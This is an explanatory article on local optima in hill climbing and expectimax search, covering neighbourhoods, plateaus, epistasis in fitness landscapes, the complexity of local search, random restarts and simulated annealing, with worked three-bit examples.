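# Local optima in hill climbing and expectimax search, and what they imply for intelligent agents

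## What are hill climbing, expectimax and a local optimum?

Hill climbing is an optimisation method that starts from a candidate solution, makes one small improvement after another, and stops when no small change helps. People use it and related methods to draw up timetables and to lay out factories and circuits. Expectimax is a planning method that considers each action an agent could take and the chance events that could follow, then picks the action with the best result on average.

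Hill climbing can stop at a local optimum, a solution that no other solution within one small step beats, even when a far better one exists further away. The solutions within one step are called the neighbourhood, and most confusion about local optima comes from forgetting it. Expectimax does not move by small steps, so it cannot get stuck in quite this way, though it has other limitations. This difference matters when asking whether a system that optimises well enough would end up behaving as a rational agent.

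### Candidates, scores and steps

Suppose someone has twenty input variables and wants to know which of them a classifier should use. A candidate answer is a string of twenty bits, with a 1 for each variable the classifier uses and a 0 for each it leaves out. The *search space* is the set of all such strings, a little over a million. The *objective function* gives each string a score, here the accuracy of the resulting classifier, and the aim is to make that score as high as possible. The *neighbourhood* of a string is the set of strings that a search can reach from it in one step, usually the twenty that differ from it in exactly one bit.

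Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel (2025), in *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes*, write these ingredients as a triple (X, f, N), where X is the space, f the function and N the neighbourhood. They call the triple a search landscape or *fitness landscape*. One of their examples is variable selection, for which they plot 2,511 local optima for a single dataset of credit applications.

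The objective function has to reduce everything to one number. In the lecture slides *Local Search & Games*, Goldfrank asks anyone about to write one whether they know what they want and whether they can express it mathematically. The neighbourhood is easier to overlook because the problem does not supply it, so whoever sets up the search chooses it. *Boosting K-means for Big Data by Fusing Data Streaming with Global Optimization* (2024) gives several examples. For points in ordinary space, the neighbours of x might be all points within distance 1 of it, or all points that differ from it in exactly three coordinates. For a travelling salesman's tour, they might be all the tours made by reversing one stretch of the route.

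With these parts in hand the two kinds of optimum take a line each:

- A *global optimum* is a candidate x\* such that f(x\*) ≥ f(x) for every x in the search space X.
- A *local optimum* is a candidate x⁺ such that f(x⁺) ≥ f(x) for every x in its neighbourhood N(x⁺).

The only difference is the set that x ranges over. Definitions differ on ties. *The Connectivity of NK Landscapes' Basins* (2008) requires a local optimum to be strictly better than each of its neighbours, so a candidate that ties with a neighbour does not qualify. The looser definition above suits hill climbing better, because a search that accepts only strict improvements stops whenever no neighbour is better, even if some are equally good.

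The word "landscape" goes back to the population geneticist Sewall Wright, and it suggests peaks and valleys. This picture helps if readers don't take it too literally. A million bit strings do not lie on a plane, and the points in a discrete space may have no natural order. Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel suggest picturing platforms floating in mid-air instead of a smooth dune.

Some authors minimise where others maximise, but minimising f is the same as maximising −f, so the local optima don't change. In the eight queens puzzle, for example, the goal is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that no two attack each other. *Local and adversarial search*, a set of lecture slides from Zurich University of Applied Sciences and Arts, first tries to reduce the number of pairs of queens in conflict to zero, and a few slides later tries to raise the number of pairs not in conflict to 28. Eight queens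 make 28 pairs, so a move that lowers the first number raises the second by the same amount. Machine learning usually minimises a "loss", a score that measures error. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, goes down the loss as hill climbing goes up a score.

### The hill-climbing algorithm

The version that textbooks call steepest ascent, or best improvement, takes three steps. Ochoa, Verel and colleagues (2014), in *Local Optima Networks*, give it in essentially this form:

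1. Choose a starting candidate s.
2. Score every member of the neighbourhood N(s), and let s′ be the best of them.
3. If f(s′) > f(s), put s′ in the place of s and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop and return s.

In a finite space, hill climbing always stops, because each move strictly raises the score and so the search can never return to a candidate it has left. It always stops at a local optimum, because the stopping condition in step 3 is the definition of one, but no step checks whether that is also the global optimum.

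The Zurich slides compare the method to climbing Everest "in thick fog with amnesia". The fog represents the search's inability to see beyond neighbouring candidates, and the amnesia represents its keeping only the current candidate and its score. The search therefore uses very little memory, but when it stops, it cannot distinguish a local optimum from a global one, because in both cases no neighbour scores better.

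Where the search ends depends on where it starts. The *basin of attraction* of a local optimum is the set of starting points from which a given search ends there. *Nearest-Better Network for Visualizing and Analyzing Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) writes it as B(x\*) = {x ∈ X | x\* = local-search(x)}, which makes the search procedure explicit. Ochoa and colleagues point out that when there are no ties, each starting point belongs to exactly one basin of steepest ascent.

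### Three bits, worked in full

A small example has eight candidates, the strings of three bits. Two strings are neighbours if they differ in one bit, so each string has three neighbours. The strings can be drawn as the corners of a cube, with edges joining neighbours. The string 000 scores 5, any string with a single 1 scores 4, any string with two 1s scores 3, and 111 scores 8.

| Start | Score | Neighbours (scores) | Steepest move | Search ends at |
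|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 5 | 100 (4), 010 (4), 001 (4) | none | 000 |
| 100 | 4 | 000 (5), 110 (3), 101 (3) | to 000 | 000 |
| 010 | 4 | 000 (5), 110 (3), 011 (3) | to 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 4 | 000 (5), 101 (3), 011 (3) | to 000 | 000 |
| 110 | 3 | 111 (8), 100 (4), 010 (4) | to 111 | 111 |
| 101 | 3 | 111 (8), 100 (4), 001 (4) | to 111 | 111 |
| 011 | 3 | 111 (8), 010 (4), 001 (4) | to 111 | 111 |
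| 111 | 8 | 110 (3), 101 (3), 011 (3) | none | 111 |

Both 000 and 111 are local optima. The score at 000 is 5 and all its neighbours score 4, while the score at 111 is 8 and all its neighbours score 3. Only 111 is a global optimum. Hill climbing reaches each local optimum from four of the eight starting points, so a climber that starts at random finishes with a score of 5 instead of 8 half the time.

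The search cannot get from 000 to 111 by flipping one bit at a time. It would have to pass through a string that scores 4 and then one that scores 3, and the rule in step 3 forbids the first of those moves because it lowers the score. The same is true of all six possible routes, one for each order of flipping the three bits.

The even split between the basins is specific to steepest ascent. A different search rule can change the basins even when the scores, neighbours and local optima stay the same. Ochoa and colleagues also describe a first-improvement rule, which picks a neighbour at random and accepts it if it scores higher. From 110, all three neighbours beat the current score of 3, so the search moves to 111 only one time in three. Otherwise it moves to a string with a single 1 and then to 000, with the score rising at each step. Averaged over the eight starts, first improvement reaches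 111 a quarter of the time, half as often as steepest ascent.

### Local with respect to what?

If the search can instead flip up to two bits in one step, it can reach six strings from 000, three that score 4 and three that score 3. None beats 000's score of 5, so 000 is still a local optimum, but its basin now contains only 000 itself. From 100, 010 or 001, the search can flip both zeros at once and reach 111, the global optimum. Seven of the eight starts now end there.

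If the search can flip up to three bits at once, 000 is no longer a local optimum, because 111, which scores higher, is now one of its neighbours, even though the scores haven't changed. Whether 000 is a local optimum therefore depends on which steps the search can take, and the claim that a search is stuck in a local optimum is incomplete unless it specifies those steps. *A Tutorial on Variable Neighborhood Search* (Hansen and Mladenović, 2003) bases a family of methods on the fact that a local optimum under one neighbourhood need not be one under another, whereas a global optimum is a local optimum under all of them.

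Hansen and Mladenović also describe a case where the choice of step matters in practice. The task is to divide data points into a fixed number of clusters, minimising the sum of squared distances between the points and the centres of their clusters. The common K-means procedure recomputes each centre as the average of its points, then reassigns each point to the nearest centre, and repeats these two small adjustments until nothing changes. On large instances, Hansen and Mladenović found that it could end up with an error of more than 100 per cent. Results improved very substantially when they added a move that relocates a centre to a data point elsewhere. Many of the solutions where K-means had stopped were evidently local optima only for a search limited to small adjustments of the centres.

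If the neighbourhoods are empty, every candidate is a local optimum and the search stops where it starts. If each candidate's neighbourhood is the rest of the space, the search is an *exhaustive search*, and the only local optima are the global ones. With three bits, the three-flip search is already exhaustive, because it compares 000 with all seven other strings. MIT's *Hill Climbing Issues* (2004), a one-page teaching slide, says that a random walk or "more steps" can solve the problem of local maxima. More steps of the same size would not help the algorithm above, which has stopped for good at 000. Longer steps can help, but the number of neighbours to compare grows quickly. A string of a hundred bits has 100 neighbours at one flip, 5,050 at up to two, and about 10³⁰ when the search may flip any number of bits.

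### Choosing actions: policy, expected value, horizon

Hill climbing returns a solution, such as a bit string or a timetable, and the route the search took to find it doesn't matter. An agent acting in an uncertain world needs a *policy*, a rule that says which action it takes after each history of observations, because the right next action depends on what has happened so far. For example, a chess player can't settle on a tenth move before seeing the opponent's first nine. UC Berkeley's *CS 188 Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2021) contrasts a policy with a complete plan, which an agent can work out in advance and simply execute.

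Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, an essay on what people mean by "optimiser", centres on the same difference. Choosing a solution means trying many candidates and keeping the best, whereas choosing actions over time means following a single path on which each choice affects what later ones can achieve. The two often occur together. A chess program plays one game and cannot take back its moves, but before each move it searches through many continuations that it never plays.

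Such a search needs a way to score an action whose result is uncertain. It usually uses the *expected value*, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In an example from the Zurich slides, a drive to the airport takes 20 minutes with no traffic, 30 in light traffic and 60 in heavy traffic, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. The expected time is 5 + 15 + 15 = 35 minutes, although none of the possible drives takes 35 minutes.

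*Expectimax* is a tree search that averages over chance outcomes and picks the action with the highest expected value. An example in UC Berkeley's notes has three actions, each leading to one of three equally likely payoffs. The first offers 3, 12 or 9, an average of 8. The second offers 2, 4 or 6, an average of 4, and the third offers 15, 6 or 0, an average of 7. Expectimax picks the first, although the third has the largest single payoff. For a sequence of decisions, the search works back from the end of the tree, averaging where the outcome is random and taking the maximum where the agent chooses.

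Expectimax can do this only for as many steps as the available computation allows. The *horizon* is the number of future steps that a planner takes into account. Within its horizon and its model of the world, expectimax considers every course of action, so it is an exhaustive search in the sense above and is not limited by a narrow neighbourhood. If the game has not ended by the horizon, the planner has to assign a value to each unfinished position. In practice this value is an estimate, given by what is known in UC Berkeley's notes as an evaluation function. According to the notes, minimax, the related method for games against a perfect opponent, is no longer guaranteed to play optimally once estimates replace real outcomes. The same is true of expectimax.

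## Why does hill climbing stop short of the best solution?

Hill climbing can stop too early at a peak, a ridge or a plateau in the landscape. A peak is a local optimum that is strictly better than all of its neighbours, such as 000 in the three-bit example.

A ridge is a narrow line of high scores that rises in a direction the search cannot step. Suppose a candidate is a pair of whole numbers (x, y) from 0 to 9, a step changes one of them by 1, and the score is x + y − 3|x − y|. Along the diagonal, the score rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 2 at (1, 1) and eventually 18 at (9, 9). But getting from (0, 0) to (1, 1) takes two steps, and the points in between, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both score −2. All ten points on the diagonal are therefore local optima, and only (9, 9) is the global optimum. A search that could change both numbers at once would be able to climb the diagonal to (9, 9).

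A plateau is a region where neighbouring candidates have equal scores. Hill climbing stops there, even if a better candidate lies at the plateau's edge. Sideways moves, which go to a neighbour with the same score, let the search cross the plateau. These moves need a limit, because the search would otherwise continue forever on a plateau with no way up.

The eight queens puzzle has many plateaus because the score only counts pairs of queens in conflict, and many positions share the same count. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, put one queen in each column and let a step move one queen within its column, which gives each position 56 neighbours. From random starts, steepest ascent solved the puzzle about 14 per cent of the time and otherwise got stuck. Successful runs took four steps on average and failed ones three, in a space of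 about 17 million positions. When the search could make up to 100 sideways moves in a row, to positions with the same score, it solved the puzzle about 94 per cent of the time, but averaged 21 steps for a success and 64 for a failure. Most of the original failures had therefore stopped on plateaus that sideways moves could escape.

### How interaction creates peaks

In eight queens, the best square for one queen depends on where the other seven stand. The *NK model*, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues developed in the late 1980s, lets researchers adjust this kind of dependence. A candidate is a string of N bits, and each bit's contribution to the score depends on its own value and the values of K other bits. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) defines the score as the sum of the N contributions. Researchers usually draw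 the contributions at random.

With K = 0, each bit has one value that is better whatever the other bits are. Any string with a bit at the wrong value has a better neighbour, so the landscape has a single peak and a climb takes at most N steps.

With K = N − 1, every bit interacts with every other. Flipping one bit changes the input to all N contributions, so the model draws all of them afresh, and a string's score gives no information about its neighbours' scores. The expected number of local optima then follows from a short argument:

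1. A string has N neighbours, so it is a local optimum if it has the highest of N + 1 independent random scores.
2. Each of the N + 1 is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is 1/(N + 1).
3. There are 2ᴺ strings, and expected counts add up even when the events are not independent. The expected number of local optima is therefore 2ᴺ/(N + 1).

For N = 20 this is 1,048,576/21, or about 50,000 local optima, of which only one is the global optimum.

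The same reasoning works for DNA, where each position can hold any of four letters. A sequence of nine letters has 27 neighbours, so one sequence in 28 should be a peak, or about 9,360 of the 262,144 possible sequences. In *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, Li and Zhang (2025) randomly shuffled the scores of a measured landscape of almost exactly this size and counted 9,342 peaks on average.

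Biologists call interaction between genes *epistasis*. The form that matters most here is *reciprocal sign epistasis*, in which two changes each lower the score on their own but raise it together. In the three-bit example, 100 scores 4. Flipping either the second or the third bit lowers the score to 3, but flipping both raises it to 8. A search that flips one bit at a time never compares 4 with 8.

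Every landscape of bit strings with more than one peak has reciprocal sign epistasis, but so do some landscapes with only one. In Kaznatcheev's example, two changes, a to A and b to B, block each other when a third position holds c. If the search can first change c to C, it may then be able to make both changes and restore c, with the score rising at every step. Because such a detour can involve any other positions in the string, nobody has found a test that determines from pairs of positions alone whether a landscape has several peaks.

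### Stopping too low and climbing too long

Hill climbing in a finite space always ends, but it may take a long time. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, distinguish two ways local search can fail. The more familiar failure is stopping at a local optimum that is worse than the global one, but the search can also take exponentially long to reach any local optimum, even when there is only one.

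Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis defined the complexity class *PLS* (polynomial local search) in 1988 to study the kind of failure in which hill climbing takes too long. A problem belongs to PLS if it has three procedures that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One produces a starting candidate, one scores any candidate, and one finds a better neighbour or confirms that there is none. Each step of the climb is therefore quick, but the definition puts no such limit on the number of steps.

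The hardest problems in PLS are called *PLS-complete*. A polynomial-time method for finding a local optimum in one of them would give such a method for every problem in PLS. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, even algorithms that don't climb can't find local optima for these problems in polynomial time.

Kaznatcheev proved that finding a local optimum in NK landscapes is PLS-complete when K is at least 2. His proof starts from a known PLS-complete problem, in which the score is the total weight of the satisfied clauses, each of the form "x or not y". He gave each clause its own bit, whose contribution depends on the two variables in that clause. Each of these bits interacts with only two others, so K = 2 is enough, and the local optima of the two problems match one for one. When K is at most 1, polynomial-time methods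 can find even the global optimum.

#### How a climb can be exponentially long

A climb can take far more steps than it needs, even on three-bit strings. Suppose the strings 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101 and 100 score 0 to 7 in that order. The only peak, 100, is one bit flip from 000. But each string in the list differs from the next by one bit, so a search that starts at 000 can pass through all eight, gaining a point at each step. The n-bit version of this construction is the Klee–Minty cube. It also has a single peak, and Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez note in *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) that it has an ascent of 2ⁿ − 1 steps. For 20 bits, that is just over a million steps.

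Steepest ascent avoids the long route here because it goes directly from 000 to 100. But Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez describe a family of single-peaked landscapes on which steepest ascent takes exponentially many steps, while choosing any improving step at random reaches the peak quickly. Kaznatcheev adapts a theorem showing that random choice can also be slow. On some single-peaked landscapes, it very probably needs at least e^(cn^(1/3)) steps, for some positive constant c, although a route of at most n steps exists from every start.

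On some landscapes, every ascent from certain starting points is exponentially long, so no rule for choosing among the improving steps can help. NK landscapes with K of at least 2 include such cases. Kaznatcheev showed that, for some positive constant c and infinitely many sizes n, there are landscapes with starting points from which every ascent takes at least 2^(cn) steps. Unlike the claim that no fast algorithm exists, this result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

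In *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints*, Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons (2019) later studied how simple a problem can be and still force a climb to be this long. They drew a problem as a graph, with a line between any two variables that interact. If the variables are n bits, the interactions are pairwise and the graph is a tree, meaning it has no loops, no ascent takes more than n(n + 1)/2 steps, which is 210 for 20 bits. Slightly richer graphs allow some exponentially long ascents, though a search with a good rule for choosing steps may avoid them.

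Kaznatcheev and Volgering constructed a problem with a simple structure and proved that every ascent from one particular start is exponentially long. They measure simplicity by pathwidth, which is low when the interactions between variables can be laid out roughly along a line. Their construction has pathwidth three, which means that the variables can be covered by a sequence of overlapping batches of at most four, with each interacting group together in some batch. It chains together n blocks of eight variables, with some weights roughly doubling from block to block. The earlier constructions they examined had a pathwidth of at least four, and they conjecture that no such construction exists with pathwidth two.

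Algorithms that do not climb can find the global optimum of problems with such low pathwidth in polynomial time by working through the batches in order. The difficulty in this case comes from allowing only improvements that change one variable at a time.

#### One local optimum or two

Hill climbing can take exponentially many steps only if the score has very many possible values. If the score is a count, such as the number of satisfied clauses out of 500, each strict improvement adds at least 1, so the climb reaches a local optimum within 500 steps.

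*Finding One Local Optimum Is Easy* (Kobayashi, Kurita and Yamaguchi, 2025) proves that finding two local optima is NP-hard for several standard problems with unweighted scores. This means that a polynomial-time method would also solve a large class of difficult problems. One of the standard problems is to choose as many points of a network as possible with no two directly connected, where a step exchanges up to three points. In this case, even deciding whether a second local optimum exists is NP-complete. The hard instances have one obvious local optimum, and finding any other means solving a difficult puzzle. This limits methods such as random restarts, which collect several local optima and keep the best. However, the limit applies to the worst case, and the paper also identifies problems where a second local optimum is easy to find.

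#### Gradient descent

Gradient descent works with continuous variables instead of bits, and it stops where the slope is zero or where going further down would leave the permitted region. John Fearnley, Paul Goldberg, Alexandros Hollender and Rahul Savani proved in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2021) that finding such a point is complete for the class of problems that are in both PLS and PPAD. The best-known problem in PPAD is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Computer scientists expect that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the gradient descent problem in general, although it is probably easier than the hardest problems in PLS.

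This hardness arises even with two variables confined to a square, because it comes from the precision required. If ε is the remaining slope that the user will tolerate, the standard upper bound on the number of steps gradient descent needs is proportional to 1/ε², so each further decimal digit of precision multiplies the bound by a hundred. Gradient descent can find a rough answer quickly, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of digits. The theorem also concerns worst-case functions, and the loss surfaces of neural networks need not be among them.

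#### Do slow climbs happen in practice?

Local search usually finishes quickly on practical problems, and Giannakopoulos, Grosz and Melissourgos (2024), in *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search*, offer an explanation. They added small random errors to the numbers that define a problem, such as the distances in a travelling salesman's tour, and bounded the expected number of steps. For many problems that can take exponentially many steps in the worst case, the bound became polynomial, from any start and under any rule for choosing improving steps. Exponential climbs therefore seem to depend on precise values that small random errors disrupt. The polynomial bounds do not cover every problem. When the task is to divide a network in two so that the links between the halves have the greatest total weight, the bound applies only to networks where no point has too many links.

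Kaznatcheev suspects that slow climbs occur in nature. In an unchanging environment, populations of the bacterium *E. coli* have continued to gain fitness for more than 50,000 generations. He takes this as a sign that they had not reached a peak, and argues that biologists should stop assuming organisms are at one. But he concedes that the populations might have crossed small valleys between measurements, moving from one easily found peak to another. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and the number of beneficial mutations was modest, with one estimate as low as 100 in the first 20,000 generations.

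### Many peaks, easy routes

When Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932, he worried that natural selection would carry a species to the nearest peak, while innumerable higher peaks might lie beyond valleys it could not cross. For decades researchers could study this problem only in models such as NK, because nobody could measure the fitness of enough variants of a real gene.

In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues edited nine DNA letters in the *E. coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. The nine letters specify three of the enzyme's amino acids. The researchers grew bacteria with nearly all 262,144 variants together in a low dose of the antibiotic, and sequenced the population before and after to see which variants had become more common. This gave them a fitness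 value for 99.7 per cent of the variants.

The enzyme did not work in most variants. The team kept the working variants and their neighbours, and analysed the largest connected region, which contained 135,178 variants. This region had 514 peaks, of which 408 were less fit than the unmutated gene. The team classed only 74 of the 514 peaks, about 14 per cent, as high.

They then simulated a million climbs from random variants, with fitter mutations more likely to take over the population. Although most peaks were low, 76.5 per cent of the climbs ended at a high one. The climbs took fewer than six steps on average. In a more realistic simulation, in which different mutants competed within each population and a population could occasionally leave a peak, 73.1 per cent reached a high peak.

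The size of the peaks' basins explains this. Papkou and colleagues count a variant in a peak's basin if at least one ascent leads from it to that peak, so their basins can overlap, unlike those of steepest ascent. The median low peak had a basin of 28 variants, while the median high peak had one of 93,597, or 69 per cent of the landscape. Nearly half of all variants had ascents to all 74 high peaks. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving bacteria can evade barriers to peak fitness* (2023) compares these peaks to Mount Fuji, which has wide slopes, rather than the Matterhorn.

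The high peaks share a slope partly because they all have one of two chemically similar amino acids, aspartate or glutamate, at the same position in the enzyme. Of the climbs that reached these peaks, 78 per cent began by acquiring one of the two. The genetic code represents similar amino acids with similar DNA sequences, so mutations easily change one into another. Papkou and colleagues suggest that this may make shared basins common in biology.

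Their evidence covers three amino acids in one enzyme, under one antibiotic, but results from other studies are consistent with it. The review *How far can you go?* describes work on the same enzyme by D'Costa and colleagues, who found extensive epistasis but also a global peak that evolution could reach from most starting sequences. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2024), in *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape*, reached a similar conclusion about a landscape for TetR, a bacterial protein that switches genes on and off.

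### What decides whether ruggedness traps a search

Li and Zhang tested whether high peaks are generally easy to reach. They first repeated the simulation on the bacterial gene and got 76.4 per cent, almost the original figure. When they included all the measured variants, some of which the original analysis had left out, the landscape had 4,055 peaks, and 69.1 per cent of climbs reached the highest 14 per cent of them. They then ran the same test on five other measured landscapes, including those of a yeast gene, a fluorescent protein from a sea anemone, and the part of the coronavirus that attaches to human cells. Across the six landscapes, this share ranged from 32.4 to 96.9 per cent.

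Li and Zhang also corrected Papkou and colleagues' claim that the landscape had about as many peaks as a completely random one, which had made the original result look more surprising. They note that this estimate treated the working variants as typical, although a working variant is more likely than a random one to beat its neighbours. The real landscape has 514 peaks. Shuffling the scores of the working variants among themselves gave about 1,490 on average, nearly three times as many, and shuffling all the scores gave about 5,900. By either comparison, the real landscape is much less rugged than a random one.

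Researchers used *Rough Mount Fuji* landscapes to vary ruggedness on its own. In these landscapes, a candidate's score falls by 1 with each step away from one chosen sequence, and a random amount with standard deviation σ is added to it. When σ was 0.5, the slope was large compared with the noise, and 96.3 per cent of climbs reached the highest 14 per cent of peaks. When σ was 10, the slope hardly mattered, and the share fell to 26.4 per cent, close to the figure of about a quarter for completely random landscapes.

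In these simulations, whether a search gets trapped depends on how strongly an overall trend guides it compared with the random variation between neighbours. The number of peaks is a poor predictor. The full landscape of the bacterial gene had 4,055 peaks and that of the fluorescent protein only 75, yet climbs on the fluorescent protein did worst of the six landscapes, with 32.4 per cent reaching the top group. Wide basins under high peaks do not guarantee success either. Higher peaks had larger basins in all six landscapes, and the correlation was strongest for the fluorescent protein. Ruggedness does not fully explain the fluorescent protein's result, because a smaller fraction of its variants were peaks than in the bacterial gene. Its climbs also generally reached the top group less often than climbs on simulated landscapes of the same size and ruggedness.

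The number of directions in which a search can step also matters. The measured landscapes vary between 4 and 15 positions, while real genomes have vastly more. Li and Zhang cite work suggesting that with very many positions, peaks that were out of reach often become reachable, because there are more ways around each valley. The difficulty is then to find a fitter variant among a great many equally fit ones, which is the plateau problem of the eight queens on a much larger scale. Measurement error may also make real landscapes look more rugged than they are, since random errors create false peaks.

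Whether a search counts as trapped also depends on how good a solution it needs. The bacterial gene has 74 high peaks, and the simulations counted a climb as successful if it reached any of them. Papkou and colleagues found that, on average, only 36 per cent of climbs from the same starting variant ended at the high peak reached most often. Many peaks provide antibiotic resistance, so a search that only needs resistance is much more likely to succeed than one that must find the single best variant.

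## How can a search escape local optima, and what does that cost?

On some problems every local optimum is also global, so a search has nothing to escape. The best-known class is *convex* minimisation. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl but not an egg box. The permitted region must also be convex, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

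If the function f being minimised is convex, every local minimum is also a global minimum. Suppose a search stops at x although another point y has a lower value. By convexity, the point a fraction λ of the way from x to y has a value of at most (1 − λ)f(x) + λf(y), which is less than f(x) for every λ above zero. There are therefore lower points arbitrarily close to x, so x is not a local minimum. The slides from Zurich University of Applied Sciences and Arts describe convex optimisation as extremely efficient in practice, with a running time that grows only polynomially.

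### When greedy choices are safe

A *greedy algorithm* builds a solution piece by piece, always adding the best piece that still fits and never removing one. This approach gives an optimal solution to the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the cheapest set of cables that connects a group of towns. Joseph Kruskal's 1956 algorithm considers the possible links from cheapest to most expensive and adds each one unless it would close a loop.

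Suppose the links between four towns cost 1 for AB, 2 for BC, 3 for AC, 4 for CD, 5 for BD and 6 for AD. The algorithm takes AB and BC, rejects AC because A and C are already connected, and takes CD. The total is 7, the lowest possible cost of connecting all four towns.

Greed is safe here because the loop-free sets of links form a *matroid*. A matroid is a finite set of elements with a rule that says which subsets count as independent, subject to three conditions:

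- The empty set is independent.
- Every subset of an independent set is independent.
- If A and B are independent and B has more elements, then A can take in some element of B that it lacks and stay independent.

The last condition matters most. It holds for cables because a larger loop-free set of links leaves the towns in fewer separate groups than a smaller one does, so at least one of its links must join two groups that the smaller set leaves apart.

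The greedy algorithm then finds a best solution, which can be proved by contradiction. Each element has a value, such as a large constant minus the cost of the link, and the elements of the greedy solution and the best solution are each listed from most to least valuable. Suppose the best solution's kth element were worth more than the greedy solution's kth. By the last condition, one of the best solution's first k elements could have joined the first k − 1 greedy choices. That element is worth more than the kth greedy choice, so the algorithm would have taken it earlier. The greedy solution therefore matches the best one in value, element by element.

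Hill climbing also can't get stuck on a suboptimal spanning tree if each step swaps one edge for another, because any tree that no single swap improves already has the minimum total weight.

A greedy algorithm can miss the best solution when the last condition doesn't hold. For example, suppose three links in a row are worth 2, 3 and 2, and no two chosen links can share an endpoint. The greedy algorithm takes the middle link for 3, which rules out the outer two, worth 4 together.

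### Random restarts

Most problems of practical interest have neither convexity nor a matroid structure. The simplest remedy is to restart the climb from another point and keep the best result. If each climb from a random start independently reaches the global optimum with probability p, the expected number of climbs needed to reach it, E, satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, because the search always makes one climb and must start over with probability 1 − p. Solving gives E = 1/p.

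Steepest ascent solved eight queens about 14 per cent of the time, so restarting until it succeeds takes 1/0.14, or about 7.1, climbs on average. About 6.1 of these fail after three steps each and the last succeeds in four, for a total of about 22 steps. The same calculation gives about 25 steps for the version with sideways moves, so the two remedies require similar amounts of search here.

Either version scores fewer than 2,000 positions on average. An unguided search that never tries the same candidate twice needs an average of (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) evaluations to find one of n solutions among |X| candidates, according to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Eight queens has 92 solutions among 16,777,216 positions, so an unguided search would score about 180,000 positions on average.

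UC Berkeley's notes call random restarts "trivially complete" because sooner or later a random start will be the global optimum. This guarantee is weak, since random guessing without any climbing offers it too. Restarts also provide no rule for when to stop, except on puzzles such as eight queens, where any position without conflicts is a solution.

Restarts also do badly on problems with many parts. For example, a 60-bit problem could consist of twenty copies of the three-bit example, with their scores added together. Steepest ascent gets each copy right half the time, so it gets all twenty right in about one climb in a million (2²⁰). Each further copy doubles the number of climbs needed, because a restart discards the correct copies along with the wrong ones.

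### Simulated annealing

*Simulated annealing* keeps its place and sometimes accepts a worse candidate. The name comes from the slow cooling of a solid, which lets its atoms settle into an arrangement with low energy. The search repeats four steps:

1. Pick a neighbour of the current candidate at random.
2. If its score is at least as high, move there.
3. If its score is lower, move there anyway with probability exp(−loss/T), where the loss is the drop in score and T is a number called the temperature.
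4. Lower T slightly, or leave it alone, according to a schedule fixed in advance.

In the three-bit example, any step away from 000 loses 1 point, and annealing accepts that loss with probability exp(−1/T). It must then accept a second loss of 1, from a string with a single 1 to a string with two, before it can step up to 111. It may also slip back to 000 on the way. Working out the expected time at a fixed temperature, and the share of time that the search spends at 111 in the long run, gives the following:

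| Temperature | Chance of accepting a loss of 1 | Expected tries to get from 000 to 111 | Long-run share of time at 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 16 | 53% |
| 1 | 37% | 29 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 126 | 99.6% |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 4,775 | over 99.99% |

A search at a high temperature finds the global optimum quickly but soon leaves it. At a low temperature, the search takes a long time to get there but then stays. Starting hot and ending cold is meant to combine the speed of the first with the stability of the second.

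In *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988), Bruce Hajek worked out how slow the cooling must be. The depth of a local optimum is the smallest total drop in score that the search must accept to reach a better score, and d is the greatest depth of any local optimum that is not global. In the three-bit example d is 2, because every route from 000 to 111 passes through a string that scores 3. Hajek proved that the probability of being at a global optimum tends to 1 if and only if T tends to zero and the sum of exp(−d/T(t)) over all times t is infinite.

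Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, explain the condition in terms of escape attempts. A search in the deepest trap keeps trying to leave, and each attempt succeeds with probability roughly exp(−d/T). If these probabilities sum to infinity, infinitely many attempts succeed. If the temperature falls too fast, the sum is finite and the search may stay trapped forever.

For the schedule T(t) = c/log(1 + t), each term of the sum is (1 + t) to the power −d/c, so the sum is infinite exactly when c is at least d. Such a schedule cools very slowly. With c = 2, the three-bit search, which has only eight candidates, takes about 3,000 steps to cool to a temperature of 0.25 and about 485 million to reach 0.1. If the deepest trap had a depth of 20 instead of 2, c would have to be at least 20, and cooling to 0.25 would take more than 10³⁴ steps.

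Annealing finds the best solution if it cools slowly enough, but this guarantee is of little practical use. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis point out that the constants in the convergence results are often much larger than the number of candidates, so the results don't establish that annealing beats exhaustive search. For very long runs, the known guarantees are better for a plain random walk that keeps a record of the best candidate it has visited.

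Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis describe an analysis by Hajek of annealing on a problem made of N identical, unconnected parts, each with three possible values. At a well-chosen temperature, annealing's expected running time grows only polynomially with N, and it does better than restarted local search. It can repair one part without discarding the others, and a state far from the optimum offers many ways to improve. Solving each part separately would be faster still, but annealing doesn't require knowing that the parts are separate.

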